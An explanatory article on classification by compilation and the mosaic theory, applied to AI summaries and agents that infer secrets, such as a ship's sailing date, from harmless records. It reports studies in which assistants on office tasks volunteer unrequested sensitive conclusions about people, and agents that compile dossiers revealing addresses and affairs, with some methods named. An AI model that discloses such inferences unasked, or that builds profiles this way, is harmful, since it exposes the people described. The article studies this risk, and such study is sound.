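# When AI Summaries Are More Sensitive Than Their Sources

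## What do "compilation" and "mosaic" mean in government secrecy?

Government secrecy rules deal mostly with single facts and documents. An official decides that a fact is secret, and every page containing it then carries a mark. Two doctrines cover the harder case of harmless items that reveal a secret when combined. Classification by compilation lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items because of what the collection reveals. The mosaic theory is an argument for withholding the harmless items themselves because an adversary could combine them. American officials were already arguing about compilations in the 1950s, and the same problem arises when an AI system summarizes many documents.

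In a hypothetical case, a staff officer asks an AI assistant to summarise a naval unit's paperwork for early March. The assistant retrieves fuel orders, leave notices and port bookings, all unclassified. The fuel orders are for about three times the usual volume, to be delivered by 9 March. The leave notices cancel all leave from the 10th, and the port bookings reserve a tug for the morning of the 12th. The summary ends by stating that the unit deploys on 12 March. This is a derived conclusion, meaning a statement in an AI system's output that does not appear in any single input.

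### What makes information classified

In the United States, classified information carries a formal government marking because its disclosure would damage national security. The rules come from the White House's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Presidents, rather than Congress, have created nearly all of this system. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper noted in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026).

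An official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have original classification authority, which is the power to declare something secret in the first place. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must fall within one of eight categories, including military plans and operations, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities of installations. Finally, the official must judge that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

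The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify information, they must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, they must choose the lower one.

The sailing date in the invented case could meet these conditions. It concerns a military operation, the summary is a government product, and the damage is easy to describe, since a hostile navy that knew the date could have a submarine waiting. If a retired sailor worked out the same date by watching the harbour, the order would not apply, because the government neither produced nor controls the sailor's conclusion.

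Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation from one of these may make an original classification decision. Each of them needs training at least once a year. The staff officer in the example almost certainly has no such authority. Under the order, an employee or contractor without it who originates information that seems to need classification must protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency with authority over the subject. That agency then has 30 days to decide. If the assistant produced its summary on 1 March, the unit could be at sea well before the agency decided.

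### Derivative classification, guides and CUI

Most classification decisions are derivative, meaning they carry forward an earlier decision rather than make a new one. In 2017, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the system, counted 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. Those are the last government-wide figures. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, ISOO stopped reporting them because the agencies' data were so poor, so the ratio is rough.

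Derivative classification means marking a new document according to the markings of its sources or a classification guide. It does not require original classification authority. The definition in an ISOO notice (2011) covers people who "extract, summarize, or otherwise reutilize" classified information, so anyone who summarises classified reports is a derivative classifier. Derivative classifiers must train every two years, put their name or identifier on the new document, and list its sources if there are several.

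Sean Bigley, a former security-clearance lawyer, gave an example on ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances. An employee condenses four documents into a one-page briefing. Two are Secret, one is unclassified, and one is Top Secret. The employee takes only a few sentences from the Top Secret portion of the last document, but the whole briefing is still Top Secret. Under this rule, called the high-water mark, an output takes the highest label found among its inputs, even if the material is paraphrased.

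Under the same rule, a new document based on the naval unit's paperwork would be "Unclassified" because every source is unclassified. Derivative classification carries earlier decisions into new documents, and these sources contain no earlier decision to classify.

The instruction to classify a summary may come from a security classification guide, an official list of the classified facts about a programme and the level of each. Agencies with original classification authority must prepare such guides, and a senior official must approve each one personally and in writing. Suppose the navy's guide makes deployment dates Secret until the unit sails. The staff officer can then use the guide to mark the summary Secret, even though nothing in the fuel orders or leave notices called for that marking. This protection works only if somebody thought to list the fact in the guide and the officer recognises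 it when it appears in a summary.

The US Navy saw part of this problem early. In July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions in which he told classifiers to consider compilation when they updated their classification guides. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the stated reason was the large volume of data on the Navy's networks and websites.

Unclassified information can also be restricted. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), an executive order, established the category to replace the various markings that agencies had invented. In the example, the leave notices name individuals and might well be CUI on privacy grounds. The summary could then need a CUI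 marking even if no one classifies the date. How far CUI status should keep records from the public is still under debate. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed legislation that would let the defence secretary exempt CUI from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026).

### The compilation clause

Under section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and is "not otherwise revealed in the individual items of information".

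The first test rules out collections that are merely large or convenient. Together, the fuel orders, leave notices and port bookings show a sailing date, which an official could reasonably classify. If they showed only that the unit had a busy fortnight, there would be no damage to describe, so there would be nothing to classify.

The second test requires reading each record on its own. A tug booking for 12 March could mean a deployment, but it could also mean a day's exercise or a move to another berth. Cancelled leave could mean an inspection. No single record reveals the deployment date, so the test is met. If one leave notice had given "deployment on 12 March" as its reason, the clause would not apply, and that notice should itself have been classified.

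The implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, leave it to an original classification authority to decide whether a compilation reveals an additional association. Ordinarily, a document's overall marking equals the highest marking on any of its portions, which are usually paragraphs. In a classified compilation, though, every portion can be marked "(U)" for unclassified while the cover is marked Secret. Because a reader could easily take this for a mistake, the document must include clear instructions on when the portions amount to a classified compilation and when they do not.

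What counts as a compilation is less obvious. Arvin Quist wrote the standard critical treatment, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, for the Department of Energy in 1991. It defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing materials, gathered from many sources into one document. A folder holding the three sets of naval records fits that definition. The sentence "the unit deploys on 12 March" does not fit it well, because it was not among the existing materials. If the assistant returned only that sentence, an official could treat it as an ordinary fact and classify it under the four general conditions, without section 1.7(e). A typical AI summary combines paragraphs that restate the records with a line or two stating what follows from them.

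The clause's text also appeared in the 2009 order's predecessor, Executive Order 13292. An earlier order, from 1982, let officials weigh the damage from disclosing a fact "in the context of other information", and classifiers disagreed about whether that phrase covered compilations. People still disagree about whether compilations of unclassified items should ever be classified.

The 2009 order remains in force. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the office's director described the order as the source of the classification rules, and no replacement had appeared by early December 2026. ISOO's list of current guidance also still includes a 2017 notice on when a compilation needs an original classification decision and who must make it.

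### Aggregation, inference and the mosaic theory

The differences between "compilation", "aggregation" and "mosaic" affect which document needs protection, but people often use the terms interchangeably. The regulation on compilations, for example, has the heading "compilation/aggregation".

In aggregation, each record reveals a small amount, and the total is sensitive. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, described this in a 1959 bulletin that *Classification of Compilations of Information* reprints in part. A single production or shipping record might cover so little material, or so short a period, that it was unclassified, but enough of them together would reveal a significant total or rate. The Commission therefore classified enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. In the naval example, one fuel order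 reveals little, but two years of orders would show how much time the unit spends at sea.

It is hard to decide how many unclassified items can be aggregated before the collection becomes classified. Quist repeats a puzzle from a 1982 article in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. The puzzle is whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, is classified. Some guides for communications equipment addressed the problem by classifying any "substantially complete" inventory. Quist objected that a clerk who decides whether 85% is substantially complete has made an original classification decision, which clerks have no authority to make.

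With inference, the sensitive information is a new fact that follows from the items. The 1959 bulletin treats this separately and calls it association. Technical data may be harmless until someone connects them with a particular programme, and the Commission advised classifying whatever indicated the connection. The number of items matters little, since a reader can infer the sailing date from three records and fifty more fuel orders would add almost nothing. Much depends on what the reader already knows. Someone unaware that ships take on extra fuel before a long voyage could read all three records and learn only that the unit had ordered fuel.

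The mosaic theory is the argument that an agency may withhold a piece of information that is harmless on its own because an adversary could combine it with others. It relies on the mosaic effect, which is that combined pieces of information can reveal more than each does separately. The name comes from an old comparison, which a federal appeals court used in 1978 when it described modern intelligence gathering as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. Courts have since accepted the argument in some cases.

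Suppose a reporter requests one of the unit's fuel orders under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. If an official has classified only the compilation, the fuel order is still unclassified, and the compilation is no reason to withhold it. Under the mosaic theory, the navy could refuse by arguing that a foreign analyst might already have the leave notices and the port bookings. The mosaic effect alone doesn't justify that refusal, because almost any record could be a piece of some mosaic. A good case for withholding has to explain which other pieces the adversary probably has and what this one would add.

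### What a language model and an agent do

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, using patterns drawn from a very large body of writing. When a user asks for a summary of stored documents, a search program usually first ranks passages by how well they match the request and copies the best matches into the model's input. The model then generates the summary from that input.

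The model can write sentences that no source contains. Each new word depends on all the retrieved passages together and on patterns from training, which cover much general knowledge about ships and fuel. The model produces a sentence that joins a fuel order to a tug booking in the same way as one that repeats either record. It receives the "(U)" on a source only if the software copies it across, and any marking on the summary must come from the model's own text or a further step.

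An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as search engines and databases. The model outputs a search query, software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the process repeats. Later searches therefore depend on earlier results. In the naval case, the agent might start with only the fuel orders, then check leave records because the fuel volume is unusual, and then check port bookings because leave has been cancelled. The staff officer never asked for those records together and may not know that the agent opened them.

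The compilation rules depend on somebody who knows a compilation exists and can bring it to an official for a decision. The Code of Federal Regulations has a rule for pages that a classified database generates on request. If the system cannot determine a page's correct marking, it defaults to the highest classification level of anything in the database and adds a warning that nobody may use the page as a source for derivative classification. That default is cautious when the database holds secrets, but for a store of unclassified logistics records, the same approach would mark the summary Unclassified even though it includes the sailing date.

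## How can a summary reveal more than its sources?

If a summary of unclassified records contains a secret, either an official marked the records wrongly or whoever wrote the summary added something to them. Arvin Quist examined both explanations in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which he wrote as the classification officer of a Department of Energy site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He concluded that officials should not classify a plain collection of unclassified items. He was thinking of clerks and experts working with paper documents, but his analysis depends on what the compiler added, and that question also arises when the compiler is a language model.

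### The keystone principle

Quist started from the keystone principle, a rule in the Energy Department's classification guides that forbids dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. He compared the secret to a classified photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If every piece were unclassified, anyone could collect them and rebuild the photograph, so officials have to classify at least the key pieces. Context, such as the name of the project that a drawing belongs to, also counts as a piece.

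By the same principle, assembling pieces that really are unclassified cannot produce a secret. Quist therefore proposed that a collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified as long as the compiler has added no "substantive value", by which he meant information. His examples are a township map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between a state's cities, and a list of one agency's report titles for a year. Clerical staff could prepare any of these. Alphabetizing a list of residents makes it more useful, but Quist did not count this as substantive value because it improves only the form.

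If a collection of this kind does reveal a secret, Quist thought the likely cause was a gap in the classification guide. Officials should write guides for an expert in the field who knows all the related information the government has released. A guide that meets this standard covers every inference such a reader could draw. The Defense Department, for example, sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists showed trends in secret research. Quist argued that if the trends needed protection, the department should have classified the titles themselves, since an adversary could collect them one at a time.

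In the case of the naval unit, his approach means examining the source records. The tug booking establishes the day of departure. Without it, the fuel orders and leave notices show only that the unit will probably leave on or soon after 10 March. An official who wants to keep the date secret should therefore classify the booking or remove whatever ties it to the unit. Classifying only the summary would leave three unclassified records that another reader could combine.

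Quist also had practical reasons, since classification costs money and staff lose respect for secrecy markings when they see them on information that anyone can obtain. His legal reason is less convincing. The executive order then in force limited classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and he argued that the government does not control papers it leaves unmarked and outside a safe. But information has to meet only one of those three conditions, and the navy plainly produces its own leave notices.

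### Counting the damage

Quist also made the argument with numbers. The three classification levels correspond to three degrees of damage, so he assumed that officials could place damage on a scale. An unclassified item counts as 0, because disclosing it does no damage, and a Confidential item counts as 1. Any number of unclassified items therefore adds up to 0, so a compilation of them contains nothing to classify.

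This assumes that damage adds up item by item. In the naval example, the fuel orders, the leave notices and the tug booking each count as 0, but disclosing all three reveals the sailing date, which would count as at least 1. Quist would answer that one of the zeros was wrong. The arithmetic therefore doesn't independently support his rule, because it only works if you already accept the keystone principle.

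He allowed for one complication in a footnote. Some officials weigh the risk of releasing an item against the benefit. Suppose ten documents each carry a risk of 1 and a benefit of 5, but the benefits don't add up because any one of the documents would answer the public's question. Releasing one is worthwhile, but releasing all ten brings a total risk of 10 for the same benefit of 5. Each document is then correctly unclassified, but the full set is not safe to release. "Unclassified" in this case means that a document is worth releasing despite some risk.

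For items that are already classified, Quist assigned a value of 1 to a Confidential item, 100 to a Secret item and 10,000 to a Top Secret item. A collection of 100 Confidential items should therefore be Secret, and a collection of 100 Secret items should be Top Secret. The values add up this way only if the items reveal different things. If 100 Confidential codes all open the same computer system, losing the whole list does little more damage than losing one code.

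Quist considered this rule sound in theory but advised against adopting it. Damage is hard to estimate, and the ratio of 100 is arbitrary, since a ratio of 10 would require only ten items. He thought officials could accept both problems because they already make such rough judgements. He was more worried about employees' clearances. At the Energy Department, an "L" clearance gave access to Confidential nuclear information, while Secret nuclear information required a "Q" clearance. An employee with an L clearance could easily read more than 100 different Confidential items in the normal course of work, and under the rule would then hold Secret information without the clearance for it. Two reports containing 60 and 50 such items would be enough. Quist asked whether the security office should request a higher clearance for the employee or penalise whoever had supplied the information.

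The same problem would come up much sooner with an AI assistant, because it can retrieve 110 Confidential items to answer one question, while a person might take months to read them. If the rule counted everything the assistant opened, a one-paragraph answer could be classified Secret. If it counted only the items in the answer, somebody would have to decide what counts as an item after the model has merged several into one sentence.

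The missile silo puzzle, in which each location is unclassified but the full list of 500 is classified, can't arise on Quist's scale, because 500 scores of zero add up to zero. Under the keystone principle, the puzzle starts from a mistake, because officials should have classified some of the individual locations.

The number of locations officials need to classify depends on the shortest list that would do damage. If any *k* locations would do it, officials have to classify 500 − *k* + 1, which leaves at most *k* − 1 for an adversary to collect. That means classifying one location if only the complete list would do damage, and 478 if any 23 locations would. The keystone principle doesn't set *k*, but an official with classification authority can choose it once and write it into a guide, so that clerks don't have to guess about each new list.

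### The "added factor"

The Defense Department took a different view. In its 1982 security regulation, which Quist quotes, it accepted that officials should not normally classify a collection of unclassified items, but made an exception for unusual circumstances in which the combination provides an "added factor". Supporters argued that some information becomes visible only when someone puts the items together, and that the collection is then the right thing to classify.

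Quist suspected that the disagreement came partly from how the two departments marked their documents. The Defense Department marks each paragraph separately. A classifier who judges a paragraph alone can miss what it reveals when combined with another, and then needs a theory of compilation to correct the error. The Energy Department did not mark nuclear documents paragraph by paragraph, partly for this reason. Quist admitted that his explanation was oversimplified, but it fits AI retrieval software, since a "(U)" on each retrieved passage doesn't show whether the passages are classified when combined.

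Criticism of the Defense Department's practice had begun much earlier, inside the department. In August 1956 the defence secretary appointed the Committee on Classified Information (1956), made up of four retired senior officers and their chairman, Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defence. The Coolidge Committee consulted about fifty people and reported in November that overclassification had become serious. It attributed part of the problem to "the attempt to do the impossible", meaning the effort to keep secrets that could no longer be kept. One example was trying to keep secret the appearance of a test aircraft that had to roll out of a factory beside a public highway. Another was classifying compilations of unclassified data.

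The committee accepted that such a compilation could help an enemy, but thought that disclosure would probably only save the enemy "some time and effort". It recommended that the department stop classifying compilations, except when official confirmation would be of substantial value to an enemy. It acknowledged the drawback that somebody would have to keep track of what the government had already made public.

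The Department of Defense still classifies compilations. Its *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) keeps the executive order's requirement that the combination reveal something new, and officials must state clearly in the classification guide which combinations are classified. Items at one level can also be classified at a higher level when combined. Quist advised against that kind of rule, although the manual sets no number of items.

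The Energy Department, for which Quist wrote, has also departed from his view. Its 1997 rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification by association or compilation*, let classifiers count the "completeness or comprehensiveness" of a collection as added value. The current version, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), refers to "selection, arrangement, or completeness". A clerk with no expertise can make a list complete, so the department can now classify a collection that Quist would have left unclassified.

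### What a model adds

Quist treated a collection differently when its compiler had used expert judgement. His examples were the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*, whose editors choose which values to include, and scientific review articles, whose authors comment on the reliability of other people's results. Such a work should be secret if the added information is secret in itself, becomes secret when connected with the existing material, or makes the existing material secret when the two are connected. Quist pointed out that officials evaluate every document in this way. Added value therefore allows an official to consider classifying a work, but does not determine whether it should be classified.

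He also distinguished collections from associations, in which the link between particular facts is the secret. In *Classification of Associations of Information* (1993), he described a shipment of ordinary hardware to a contractor that makes only one product, a classified subsystem. The shipment may have to be secret because it shows what goes into the subsystem. An expert's visit to a classified plant can also show what the plant is working on, and during the Manhattan Project such visitors often travelled under assumed names. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the Wharton School, gives a more recent example in its report on generative AI in the US military. A satellite image of a field may be unclassified on its own, but highly classified when combined with the date, time, location and details of the satellite's orbit.

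Quist's rule about collections assumes that they contain no association of this kind. The current Energy Department regulation also distinguishes associations from compilations. Under it, the naval unit's sailing date is an association, while two years of its fuel orders are a compilation. Someone who fully accepts Quist's rule can therefore still classify the sentence "the unit deploys on 12 March".

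The regulation has different marking rules for the two. When an association appears in a document with portion markings, the classifier marks each associated portion at the level of the combination. Under this rule, the lines about fuel, leave and the tug in the naval summary would all be marked Secret, and nobody could later copy one of them out as unclassified.

A model can add information to its sources in several ways. In the table, the assistant has searched 400 unclassified records.

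| What the model does | Example from the naval summary |
|---|---|
| Selects | It uses three records out of 400 because they bear on when the unit will leave. |
| Links | It connects the tug booking with the fuel orders because both concern the same unit. |
| Fills gaps | It applies general knowledge that ships take on extra fuel before a long voyage. |
| Evaluates | It treats a one-day exercise as unlikely and gives deployment as the explanation. |
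| States completeness | It reports that the unit has no other port booking in the next 60 days. |
| Confirms | It gives, from the navy's own records, a date that a newspaper had only guessed. |

Selection adds value in Quist's sense only when it takes judgement. Returning every record that contains the unit's name is clerical work. An assistant that chooses three records out of 400 because they bear on a departure is doing something closer to what the handbook's editors do. An agent that looks up leave records because the fuel volume is unusual is doing what a logistics analyst would do.

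It is harder to say whether links and evaluations add information, because Quist did not count a conclusion as added if a reader could deduce it from the items. When the Army argued that a list of unit ratings was secret because it showed combat potential, he replied that the ratings already showed it. By the same reasoning, a sailing date that followed strictly from the records would add nothing, and officials would have marked the records incorrectly.

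The date in the example does not strictly follow from the records. Reaching it takes general knowledge about ships and fuel, and a judgment that an exercise is less likely than a deployment. Quist would normally count both as additions. But he also told classifiers to assume an expert reader who knows all related public information, and an expert in naval logistics would fill the gap with the same knowledge. His analysis therefore supports two conclusions. An official may classify the summary because the model added value, and should have protected the records because an expert could have done the same. In practice, an official who finds such a sentence has reason to do both.

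Recognizing that a collection is complete takes no expertise, but its completeness can still be new information. An assistant that has searched all 400 records can report that there are no further bookings, a fact that no single record contains. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Quist quoted in support of his own rule, allowed officials to classify the fact that a collection is complete for its purpose, or that it represents an official evaluation. NASA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Combination, interrelation or compilation* (2008), listed both as examples, along with how the information is compiled. NASA's later rule, *Compilation*, drops the three examples and repeats the executive order's test of an additional association or relationship.

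The Coolidge Committee made an exception for confirmation. A foreign navy may already have read a newspaper's guess of 12 March, and a leaked navy summary giving the same date would confirm the guess. A model has no authority to speak for the navy, but the reader of the leak would see that the date came from the navy's own records. If the staff officer had approved the summary and sent it on, it would be close to an official statement. Quist reported a related case in which one person wrote a document and another published it as their own, because it would have been classified under the true author's name.

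### Summaries that reveal less, and summaries that are wrong

A summary can also be less sensitive than its sources. According to the Defense Department's 2025 manual, analysts can convey intelligence without revealing its source, the method of collecting and analysing it, or the mission it supports. Suppose a Secret report states that a dockworker told an American officer that a foreign frigate will be under repair until May. If only the dockworker's role is secret, the sentence "the frigate is unavailable until May" could go to many more people. An assistant that applies the high-water mark would still label it Secret, and the label would stay until someone checked the sentence against a classification guide. The Mack Institute also warned about overclassification, because it slows the sharing of intelligence with allies.

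Leaving out the secret part does not always protect it. Quist's example was a material that can hold liquid uranium in a foundry. If the same material has a secret use elsewhere that also involves liquid uranium, a paper that mentions only foundries still gives that use away. An assistant could make the same mistake when writing for the naval unit's kitchen. "Order no fresh food after 11 March" reveals the sailing date to within a day, even though it does not mention ships or fuel.

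Summaries that give only totals are generally no safer. When an assistant replaces two years of fuel orders with one figure, it hides the supplier's prices and delivery dates, but it also gives an adversary a total they would otherwise have had to add up themselves.

A confident conclusion can do harm even if it is wrong. Suppose the tug was only going to move the ship to another berth. The assistant's statement about 12 March would then add nothing to anyone's knowledge, so it would not count as substantive value in Quist's sense. But a foreign navy might still believe the statement and send a submarine, and the sailors' families might still cancel their plans.

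Such statements can be unsafe to release even if they are often wrong. An adversary who knows only that the unit will sail sometime in March would give each date about a 3% chance. If the assistant's dates are right six times in ten, its summary raises the chance for one date to 60%, which is probably enough for the adversary to decide where to put a submarine.

Officials have no easy way to handle a false conclusion. If they mark it Secret, colleagues may take the marking as a sign that it is true. If they correct it by giving the real date, they put the secret into an unclassified exchange. Withdrawing the summary without comment avoids both problems but leaves anyone who has already read it believing the wrong date.

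### What changes when compiling is cheap

Officials sometimes classify information that an adversary could find out anyway, because finding it out would use up the adversary's people and money. They do this with some scientific data. Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that set the threshold at 15 person-years of work. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he considered extending the idea to collections. Officials could classify a collection if it took substantial effort to produce and an adversary would need about as much effort to produce it.

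He rejected this "substantial effort" exception because producing scientific data takes expertise, while the collections he had in mind take only labour. He found the same distinction in commercial law. Most American appeals courts did not grant copyright for labour alone, and rearranging public information did not create a trade secret.

Cheap AI is another reason to reject the exception. Suppose a collection once took 15 person-years to produce and an agent can now produce it in a week. If the government withheld the collection, an adversary used to need 15 person-years to reproduce it, and now needs only a week. The "some time and effort" that the Coolidge Committee described is now very little. Quist's distinction between labour and expertise also matters less, because a model supplies both. An adversary without the right experts might once have missed a conclusion that took expert judgement.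 To the extent that models can make the same judgement, the adversary needs only a model and the records.

An AI model still needs the records to compile a summary, and many unclassified records are not public. Quist's typical example was a list of report titles that anyone could look up, but fuel orders and leave notices are more likely to sit on an internal network behind a password. Without those records, a foreign analyst with an excellent model could not work out a ship's sailing date, but could read it in a leaked summary. Easier compiling therefore weakens the case for restricting summaries of public material but has little effect on the case for restricting summaries of internal material.

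AI agents strengthen the case for restricting the individual records. Scattered records used to have some protection, which lawyers call practical obscurity, because finding and connecting them took work. An agent can do much of that work quickly, so an adversary who gets into the network may no longer need an analyst who knows where to look. The Defense Department's manual already lists logistical resupply, deployment data and personnel among the things officials should consider when they write a guide. It also includes the questions of whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence" and whether, and for how long, classification can protect the information effectively.

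Restricting pieces is difficult, however. 400 records form 79,800 possible pairs and more than 10.5 million possible sets of three. Quist wanted guides to cover every inference that an expert could draw, but no official could check that many combinations by hand. The navy could use its own model to look for revealing combinations, though it would then have to protect the results. If it responded by classifying most of its paperwork, it would recreate the problem that the Coolidge Committee found in 1956, when so many papers were classified that many staff had become casual about all of them.

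It makes more sense to restrict the record that is least disruptive to classify. Classifying the tug booking would burden one harbour office for a few days, whereas classifying every fuel order would burden the navy's suppliers all year. Restricting the booking would also hide the exact date, although the other records would still point to a departure soon after 10 March. If the harbour staff have no clearances and need the booking to do their work, the navy can still classify the summary and accept that anyone who obtains all three records can work out the date.

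## How much can current AI systems piece together?

In tests published up to December 2026, AI agents worked out home addresses, love affairs and the names behind anonymous accounts from scattered public information, at costs from a few dollars to about $100 a person. Assistants given an ordinary office task also revealed sensitive conclusions in most of the cases researchers designed to test for this. Nearly all of this evidence concerns private individuals, partly because volunteers can tell researchers whether a conclusion is right, while a navy would not confirm a sailing date.

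### Conclusions nobody asked for

The staff officer in the naval example asked for a summary of paperwork and also got a sailing date. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 test cases for this kind of situation. In their illustration, an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant opens the employee's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". The report goes to the employee's manager and mentions that the employee may be looking for another job. This example involves no attacker, whereas earlier work by Vaidehi Patil and colleagues studied an attacker who questions several agents in turn.

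A case counts only if the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it with high confidence, and some combination of two or more results supports it. This is close to the compilation clause in the American executive order, except that AI models, rather than an official, judge whether a set of results supports a conclusion.

The team started each case with a sensitive conclusion based on privacy laws and policies, split it into two to five fragments, and put each fragment in a tool result that also held information the task required. They wrote the user's request last, so that completing the task required opening every result that contained a fragment. Each case offers six tools. The model chooses which to use based on their descriptions, receives their stored results, and writes its answer.

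Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and 88.6% of their answers stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion. The differences between models were small, from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To score both results at once, the team took the harmonic mean of the completion rate *C* and the share of answers without a leak, 1 − *L*:

H = 2*C*(1 − *L*) / (*C* + 1 − *L*)

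The average was 20.4 out of 100, because a harmonic mean stays low when either of its two parts is low.

The leaks were unnecessary, as two answers to the same request show. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B were asked to check whether two records in a background review matched. Both opened the same records and correctly reported a match, but only Qwen3-32B added that a coded marker in the file referred to custody and a court outcome.

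Leaks became more common with more fragments, rising from 78.7% of answers with two fragments to 93.4% with five. Having more pieces didn't make the conclusion harder to reach, because the task required the model to open all five results anyway and each extra fragment was another hint. Qiao and colleagues also checked whether their design had inflated the figures. Removing the irrelevant tools left the leak rate at 85.5% for the two models they retested, and so did letting the models open tools one at a time. Across all six models, the leak rate was still 82.3% in the third of cases whose wording overlapped least with the conclusion.

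Some of the cases are weaker than the expense report. In one that the team published in full, a support worker wants to know whether two records belong to the same ticket. One record contains a coded marker, and the other contains a legend for it. The supposedly sensitive conclusion is that a person "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". Reaching it takes only a lookup, whereas working out the sailing date took knowledge of ships and a judgement about what was likely. It is also hard to see whom the conclusion would harm. Of the 65 reasoning patterns that the team used to build cases, 14 involve looking up or decoding something.

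Every case contained a sensitive conclusion for the model to find, so the 88.6% does not estimate how often assistants leak in daily use. The exact rates are also uncertain, because people who reviewed a random 30% of the cases agreed with the AI judge on 90.3% of its decisions about completion and leaks. The results are still a bad sign for the staff officer, because when a task gives a model all the pieces, the model usually reports the conclusion they support, even if nobody asked for it.

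Four of the models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. When they did so, the leak rate in final answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the written reasoning contained the conclusion in 82.4% of runs. In 440 of 4,000 runs, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. An organisation that checks only the answers would miss those cases, and anyone with access to the stored reasoning could read the conclusion.

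TOP-Bench uses invented people, but a Harvard-led study described in Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) used real records. Its 465 participants installed an app that sent data such as photos, calendars and contacts from their phones to a language model. The model often correctly inferred sensitive facts about them and their friends, but was sometimes wrong. The researchers had told it to speculate, so the study is evidence of what a model can infer from private records, but provides little evidence about unprompted leaks.

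### Dossiers from public sources

An investigator wants the conclusions that an office assistant should leave out. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles dossiers on people from public online sources. The sources included commercial databases and services that search past data leaks, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*). About 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 read their whole dossier and answered questions about it. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100.

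The agent reported some things that, as far as the volunteers knew, were not written down anywhere. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes a volunteer who was sure that no website gave their home address and thought the agent must have deduced it. The agent also put together the dates of two of another volunteer's relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they had believed was well hidden.

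The agent also used technical traces that few people think about. Programmers often keep their work in Git, which records a time and time zone with each saved change, and the agent inferred from these records which time zone a person had been in. It also guessed web addresses under a known domain until it found pages that existed. A dossier mixes conclusions the agent deduced with facts that were merely hard to find. Other discoveries, such as a volunteer's unpublicised family tie to a senior military officer, were surprising in either case.

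To compare the agent with professionals, the team hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. They and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering family, relationships, home and similar matters. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. They answered 55% of the questions correctly, taking about four hours and costing $284 per volunteer on average. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

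The comparison covered only seven people and allowed only online work, whereas investigators normally also interview witnesses and visit places. It shows that an agent can do the desk work much more cheaply, but not that it can replace an investigator.

The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a dossier like theirs, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. They were guessing, since they weren't investigators. If they were roughly right, the 15 person-years in the Manhattan Project guideline that Arvin Quist mentioned would be enough to produce about 1,000 dossiers, at 2,000 working hours a year. The agent could write that many for about $100,000. Looking people up is easier than doing physics, but an hour of either counts the same under a rule that measures protection in hours of labour.

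The volunteers rated their dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, yet nearly 97% of them found at least one mistake. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. These figures are compatible because, if 3% of statements are false and the errors are independent, a dossier with 100 statements has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿 reported that 13% of the false statements the study assessed could have done serious harm.

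### How deep the conclusions go

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, sorted personal information by how much work it takes to find. The easiest tier is direct information, such as an email address on a university page. Next is information a reader can infer from one text. For example, a blogger who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. The hardest tier is what the team called aggregated mosaic information, which has to be pieced together from several sources.

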